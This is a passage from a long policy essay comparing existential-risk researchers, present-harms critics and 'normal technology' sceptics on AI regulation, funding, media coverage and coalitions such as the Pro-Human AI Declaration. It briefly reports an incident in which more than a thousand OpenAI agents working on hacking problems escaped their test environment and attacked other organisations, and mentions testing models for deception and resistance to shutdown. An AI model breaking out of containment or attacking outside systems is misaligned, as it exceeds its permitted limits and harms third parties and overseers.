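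Ringer mainly argues that companies "launder responsibility" to their tools, and that the danger of disempowerment comes from people's deliberate decisions. OpenAI chose to run more than a thousand agents on hacking problems, and it built the test environment that failed to hold them. A headline about rogue agents hides both decisions, just as "the computer got it wrong" would hide what the Detroit police did.

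This is right about the companies, but it doesn't refute the idea of misalignment. A man is responsible if his dog bites a child, but the dog is still dangerous. The charge also doesn't fit many existential-risk researchers, who blame the companies as loudly as Ringer does. Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, for example, wants executives to face criminal liability.

### Regulatory capture

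An industry can capture regulation without bribing anybody. Officials who lack technical staff ask the leading companies for advice, and the companies recommend rules that they already follow. Even a sensible rule can protect those companies from competition. If compulsory testing cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $100 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the tests, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 50%.

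Gebru told Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", and that companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing law. She spoke two days after six companies signed the White House Accord, which was a clear example of self-policing.

Other critics worry about companies cooperating to slow down. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, reports that Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, saw a call for "a cartel of billionaire AI companies". Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. If each company pays for an enormous training run mainly because the other does, an agreement to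 wait saves both of them money even if it makes nobody safer.

An agreement of this kind is structured like the safety agreements existential-risk researchers want. But a safety agreement also benefits outsiders, whereas a cartel benefits its members at their customers' expense, and the public can't tell which one it is getting from a company's own account of its motives. An outside regulator who set the terms and checked the results would help. The suspicion of regulatory capture is also much more plausible for some proposals than for others.

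| Proposal | How leading companies could gain | How well the charge fits |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises with auditors the companies hire | They avoid binding rules | Very well |
| A slowdown agreed among the companies | They spend less and keep their lead | Well |
| Licensing by a regulator | The cost keeps newcomers out | Fairly well, unless small developers are exempt |
| Strict liability and punitive damages | Hardly at all, since they would pay more | Badly |
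| A ban on training above 10^24 operations | They could go on selling old models without new rivals | Badly, since they could no longer build better ones |

The people most worried about extinction tend to want the measures at the bottom of the table. Anthropic's market value depends on the hope of better models, and a treaty that forbade them would destroy much of that value.

### Enforcing the laws that exist

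Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, wrote in September 2026 that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books", as Wright reports. She thinks prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products.

Her most interesting suggestion concerns the race between companies. In 1934 the Supreme Court ruled against R. F. Keppel & Bro., which sold sweets to children through a form of lottery. Its competitors had to copy the scheme or lose business. The Court held that the FTC could stop a company from pressing its rivals into "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt", even when the practice wasn't a crime. Khan reads this as a rule against races to the bottom. If courts agreed, the FTC could act against a company that cut corners on safety knowing that its rivals would have to follow. Existential-risk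 researchers want new laws to address a very similar problem, although a judge might hesitate to apply a case about selling sweets to AI safety.

Officials can use existing law immediately. Barrett wants to start with enforcement and modest new rules against fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, partly as practice for "drastic pull-the-plug options" in case they become necessary.

The incidents of 2026 show gaps in existing laws. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the agents which attacked other organisations were still in development or testing, so no customer had bought a defective product. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who mean to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want legal safety rules for AI research itself. People who fear an AI takeover need such rules too,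 but MacCarthy and Beier argue for them without mentioning extinction.

The Detroit case shows a slower kind of failure. Existing law did work, but the settlement came more than four years after the arrest.

### AI as Normal Technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about superintelligence for a different reason. Their argument, from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is a forecast that would hold even if every AI executive were sincere. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, as opposed to something like a new species. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

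Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Diffusion is usually slow because people have to change how they work and decide who is to blame for errors. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, courts and governments will have time to adapt.

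Because of this forecast, they prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing attacks and accidents, for example by fixing software flaws faster. Restricting who can build powerful models would require close control of a technology that many people can make, and would concentrate it among very few. If AI turns out to be normal, that control and concentration would have been unnecessary.

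In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and that of *AI 2027* as rival worldviews, each of which seems obvious to the people who hold it. They also found it strange that many people adopted their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. If one product can change somebody's view of the whole future of AI, they ask, how good was the evidence for that view? The same question applies to anyone who now expects superintelligence in 2027 because of one METR report.

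Narayanan updated the argument in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing. In a note on the chart, he warns that people can hand a task to AI without automating the whole process around it, and that automating the process needn't speed up progress. At many software companies, AI already writes nearly all the code, yet these companies still need human engineers and release products only moderately faster. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse if everyone gets ideas from similar models.

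He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to delegate. He considers this human bottleneck good, because it gives people a chance to notice and correct mistakes. AI that improved itself in a loop without people could remove that chance. He calls this loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds or superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a leading campaign group, wants to halt the same activity, although it disagrees with this leading sceptic about almost everything the activity might lead to.

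METR's estimate, published in November after Narayanan's note, counts against part of the note. If the estimate is roughly right, handing work to AI did speed up progress at one company. The argument about diffusion also has a gap, because an AI company can be the first to adopt its own models, without waiting for a hospital board or a law firm's partners. Models could therefore improve quickly inside the company even if adoption elsewhere were slow. Slow adoption would still slow their effects on the outside world, which is why Narayanan thinks the important bottlenecks are external.

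Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, offers a way to compare the two worldviews by dividing the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then transform the world very fast. Each claim covers the direction, speed and scale of change. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the direction but doubt the speed. This disagreement is narrower than one over whether AI is a tool or a new species, and the next few years should provide evidence about it.

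### Replies to the charge of self-interest

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply to Gebru's account of motives. Scott Alexander is a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, so he is defending his own side. He first cites people who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the *AI 2027* team, left OpenAI, he risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried, so a financial interest in AI doesn't reliably make people fear it.

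Alexander then shows that some executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei joined a debate with Yudkowsky about how to prevent an AI disaster in October 2013, when OpenAI didn't exist and he had no job in technology. Gebru's own recollections support this. She told Duran that in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, she asked Elon Musk why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every single human.

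Some of the commercial explanations are also too flexible. Gebru suggested to Duran that executives had stepped up their warnings before selling shares, and were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell them. Because her explanation fits both outcomes, it does little to explain either. Anthropic sold its shares two weeks later.

This evidence rebuts the claim that executives don't believe what they say, but not the claim about capture, because a sincere person can still write rules that suit his company. In 2017 Amodei said he hoped AI companies could be made to cooperate, and Bedoya objects to that kind of cooperation whatever its purpose. The survey also doesn't show that the danger is real, because it records opinions, not observations. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) take a sensible middle position in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accepting that the executives may be acting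 in their own interest but arguing that it would be reckless to dismiss the danger.

Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* have used the same tactic against it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the idea's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. They may well wish it, but that has no bearing on how quickly organizations such as law firms adopt new software.

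### Where the disagreement lies

| | Existential-risk researchers who want binding law | Present-harms critics | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do | Outperform people at nearly everything, perhaps within years | Less than its makers say | A great deal, but its effects will spread slowly |
| What counts as evidence | Theory, together with early failures | Documented harm to real people | The history of earlier technologies |
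| Future generations | Matter greatly to many of them | Often an excuse to neglect people alive now | Not central to the argument |
| Companies | Don't trust their promises | Don't trust their promises or their warnings | Examine their data, whatever their motives |
| Who has to prove what | Developers must prove safety before they build | Companies must prove their products safe, and forecasters must prove the danger | People who want drastic restrictions must justify them |

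The dispute about future generations used to matter more. Many existential-risk researchers were influenced by longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres distrust this tradition. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she was mainly interested in how eugenics influenced the people who set out to build human-level AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, makes a related objection about people alive today. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that waiting for an existential threat implies that harms to marginalised people "don’t matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

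The current estimates make future generations largely unnecessary to the argument. Suppose that one law would certainly save 100,000 lives over the next ten years, and that another would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone in that time. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the two laws save the same number of lives on average if the second reduces the chance by

100,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0012 percentage points

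or about one in 82,000. Hubinger's and Turner's estimates of the ten-year risk are thousands of times higher. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that Christiano considers a takeover within a single year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If any of these figures is even roughly right, a law that removed a thousandth of the danger would be worth passing for the sake of people now living, including the people Whittaker has in mind. Future generations would matter again if the risk were one in a billion, or if it lay a century away.

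A critic who accepts this arithmetic still has two good answers: the probabilities are guesses while the Detroit arrest is a fact, and counting deaths leaves out injustice. The police wronged Robert Williams even though he survived. The first answer is about standards of evidence. Gebru asks for the proof a scientist would want before announcing a discovery, whereas existential-risk researchers ask for the proof a safety engineer would want before letting people cross a bridge. The scientist's standard seems more suitable for deciding whether to believe a probability estimate, and the engineer's for deciding whether somebody may build something dangerous.

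The two groups' positions on the burden of proof are closer than they seem. AI Now wants companies to show that a product is safe for the people it affects, and supporters of licensing want them to show the same of a frontier model. Nobody required the Detroit police to prove that their software worked before they acted on it, or OpenAI to prove that its test environment was secure before it put more than a thousand agents inside.

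## Whether the two concerns compete, and the laws both sides want

Many present-harms critics also believe that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Critics argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever is devoted to a speculative danger can't help the people AI is hurting now.

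The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms combines several claims. Such talk might make the public less worried about those harms, push them out of the news, divert research money, or use up legislators' time, and any of these could happen without the others. Interest in AI, investment in it and fear of extinction also all rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so it is hard to tell whether the fear drove the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT is the simpler explanation.

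### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

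The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
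| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument, and it didn't recur in the larger Study 3. That study's figures imply a true effect somewhere between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. In every group, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

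These experiments tested the effect of five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from months of news. Participants could also rate two dangers as equally serious, whereas a foundation can spend each dollar only once, and a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another. Legislators also listen to lobbyists, donors and party leaders, whose priorities may differ from the public's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. Hoes made a similarly limited claim to the University of Zurich, saying that people who discuss distant dangers don't necessarily become less alert to current ones.

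Campaigners against extinction risk from AI may need the public's concern about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They think extinction is a poor subject for mobilising people, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Critics focused on present harms might fairly wonder whether groups that adopt such messages will still care about jobs after they get the treaty they want.

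### What the news covers

Present harms also got the most news coverage, at least until late 2024. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the US articles, 37.3% covered economic, social or environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% failures of AI systems themselves. The last category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as extinction, so the share covering extinction must have been smaller.

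*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that media coverage used more language of warning and danger after ChatGPT's release, and referred more often to "AI risks" without specifying any. That vagueness could hurt present-harms critics, whose case depends on particular victims and companies.

Neither study shows what newspapers would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Allaham and colleagues retrieved only about a sixth of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. No comparable count seems to exist for the autumn of 2026, when warnings from Anthropic's staff reached a huge audience.

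### Researchers and money

The most detailed evidence on research comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers, on subjects such as alignment and misuse, rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers, on subjects such as discrimination and privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period but stayed at 5–7% of the total.

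Ethics research therefore grew along with the field. But its share at the mainstream conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, which is consistent with safety research crowding out some ethics research. Most of the new safety research isn't directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with AI control, AI scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons.

Silva's more damaging finding is that only eight of the safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Even papers showing that filters for toxic language harmed speakers of African American English appeared as ethics research. Roytburg and Miller found that the researchers are separated too, with 83% of collaborations in their sample of 6,442 papers staying within safety or within ethics. As a result, few safety researchers work with anyone who would point out gaps like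 the one Silva found, though this separation isn't competition.

Existential-risk researchers have far more money than the other side. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave the field $400 million in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces a fund for the other side, through which ten foundations will spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of the 2026 estimate for Coefficient Giving alone. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* puts the fund's first grants, in May 2026, at a little over $18 million.

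The large gap doesn't show that one side took the other's money. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, so an extra dollar for AI safety might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Humanity AI's money comes from different foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and MacArthur, which made this commitment despite years of talk about extinction. Proving diversion would require showing what donors would have funded instead, and no study seems to have done that.

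### What legislators do

The evidence on lawmaking is the weakest. Nobody appears to have measured whether attention to extinction keeps other AI bills from getting a hearing or a vote, and individual cases support different answers.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The order covered dangerous models as well as discrimination, privacy and workers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so both sides lost provisions they wanted. The EU's AI Act likewise combines duties for the most powerful models with bans on practices such as social scoring.

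The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are narrower, and they rely on safety plans that companies write themselves. Silva notes that most of these plans have no trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. Under a plan without one, a model could systematically disadvantage Black job applicants without reaching any threshold at which its developer had promised to act. This is the clearest case of concern about extinction shaping a rule in a way that excludes present harms, although it doesn't show that legislators would otherwise have passed a law against discrimination.

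The two concerns would compete most directly if Congress passed rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for blocking state laws on biased software or children's chatbots. One side would then lose laws it wants so that the other could get its own. The FRONTIER Act doesn't go that far, because it would block state rules only on frontier models and catastrophic risk.

### Where the policies overlap and where they collide

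Experts who consider both kinds of harm don't divide neatly into two camps. When Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel to choose three top concerns from 24, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Another 23.5% chose concentrated power, and 22.1% chose disinformation. MIT's summary of the study calls for enforceable rules, which might include liability and compulsory insurance, and says some risks may also need competition policy and labour protections.

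The table compares what the main proposals offer each side.

| Measure | Use against extinction or loss of control | Use against present harms | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Find dangerous abilities before anyone uses the model | Find biased or faulty systems before they hurt people | Both sides |
| Liability | Makes recklessness expensive | Compensates victims | Both sides |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes hidden dangers in a company's models | Exposes hidden harm to workers and customers | Both sides |
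| Limits on corporate power | Make it harder for a few people to seize control | Reduce companies' hold over workers, customers and politics | Both sides |
| Caps on training compute | Slow the most dangerous work | Little, apart from less demand for data centres | Mainly existential-risk researchers |
| Rules on discrimination and labour | Little, though labour rules might slow gradual disempowerment | Address the harm directly | Mainly present-harms critics |
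| Restricting open model weights | Keeps dangerous models away from attackers | Makes independent research and competition harder | The aims conflict |
| Government access to models | Lets officials test them before release | May give police, armies and spies new tools | The aims conflict |

Even when both sides support the same measures, they disagree on some points. Someone afraid of a takeover may prefer one closely watched project to ten competing ones, while someone afraid of monopoly would want the opposite.

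The two concerns conflict more sharply over open weights. Silva used open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort those 69,290 papers, and other independent critics rely on similar tools. A law could restrict only models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities, which would leave most open models alone. But that compromise would cover less and less as developers learned to build dangerous models cheaply.

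Which government agency gets access to AI models matters a great deal. The National Security Agency, which would receive models' weights under Senator Warner's bill, has the expertise to test models for hacking skills, but it also conducts surveillance. A civilian testing body with no power to use the models would suit both sides better.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest attempt at a coalition so far is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which groups 33 principles under five themes. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the participants wrote it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans before publishing it on 4 March. The Future of Life Institute announced it and commissioned a supporting poll.

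The Declaration gives existential-risk researchers much of what they wanted. It repeats the conditional ban from the Statement on Superintelligence. It also demands off-switches, bans designs that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, and requires outside review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is in doubt.

Other principles address current harms. Chatbots would have to pass tests of whether they increase suicidal thoughts before release, and people could have their personal data deleted from training sets. One principle addresses both concerns by imposing criminal penalties on executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

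Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed. Meredith Whittaker of Signal also signed, although she has accused people worried about extinction of ignoring the marginalised. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a large teachers' union and several evangelical leaders. Another signatory, Mike Kubzansky, runs Omidyar Network, one of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI. Gebru, Bender and Hanna are not on the list, and neither is the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped Robert Williams sue Detroit.

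They may be absent partly because none of the text's 33 principles is about discrimination. A coalition this wide might have struggled to write one, since its members could all oppose "bias" and mean different things by it. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets complained of bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that rejected people of colour.

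The Declaration also contains no limit on training compute, no position on open weights and no protection for whistleblowers. It says that monopolies "must be avoided" but doesn't say how, or who would conduct the outside reviews. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters, and the Declaration's website reports that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm. Respondents chose between opposing statements, so the results show which broad direction they prefer but give little evidence of whether they would accept a particular law and its drawbacks.

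The alliance has produced policy papers as well as a list of names. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists papers from July 2026 on both liability for catastrophic harm and child safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a classification of how safety and ethics researchers treat one another: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, or "critical bridging". The Declaration mostly fits coexistence, since each group added its own principles and few of them required anyone to give something up.

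### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a theory of this kind of cooperation five years earlier in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowing the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who can't settle a deep disagreement but face an urgent practical problem agree on what to do and leave the reasons aside. Governments with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

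Stix and Maas think unity makes experts more persuasive. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals, won over American officials and helped bring about the 1972 arms treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and probably lost influence over policy.

Their suggested areas for agreement include military AI, disinformation and surveillance. On surveillance, one side wants to protect people from today's companies and police, while the other fears that a future government could use the same tools to entrench its values forever. A similar argument applies to disinformation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, for example by adding to political turmoil. If so, people worried about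 extinction have their own reason to reduce those harms.

Stix and Maas also identify three weaknesses. An agreement may break when a new question exposes the differences underneath. It may end a debate before one side has persuaded the other of a better policy. Or it may contain principles so vague that nobody can act on them, which Stix and Maas consider the worst outcome. Several of the Declaration's principles are this vague, including the demand that AI be "transparent, accountable, reliable".

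Compulsory outside testing is a good test of the theory, because both sides want it and their reasons lead to different laws.

| Design question | If the aim is to prevent loss of control | If the aim is to prevent cases like the Detroit arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Who must submit to testing? | The few companies with the most capable models | Anyone who uses AI to make decisions about people, including the police |
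| When? | During training and before internal use | Before deployment and regularly afterwards |
| What do testers look for? | Hacking, deception and resistance to shutdown | Errors for each group of people, and what staff do with the results |
| Who sees the results? | Mainly officials, since details could help attackers | The public, and especially the people affected |

A law based only on the middle column would not have covered the Detroit software, which was far from the frontier. The breach at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were still being tested, so a law based only on the last column would not have covered it.

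The scoring would differ too. Suppose a law allows face-recognition software an error rate of up to 5%. Testers try it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are darker-skinned women. If the software is wrong about 34.7% of those women and 0.8% of everyone else, its overall error rate is

0.1 × 34.7% + 0.9 × 0.8% ≈ 4.2%

It passes, although it fails more than a third of the women. A law against discrimination would need a separate limit for each group. A law against catastrophe would give more weight to the worst thing a model did in any test than to either average.

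Testers would also need different skills. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while fewer than 1% drew on deployed systems and fewer than 1% on audits. An inspector trained in that kind of research might be very good at finding a model that hides its abilities but never think to ask how a police officer chose the witness for a line-up.

The two sides could still pass one law. It could create independent testers whom companies neither choose nor pay, give those testers access to records, and let a regulator block a system that fails. The same powers could cover separate tests for each side's concerns. Their different reasons for supporting the law would matter again when the regulator had money for 50 inspectors and had to divide them between AI companies and police departments.
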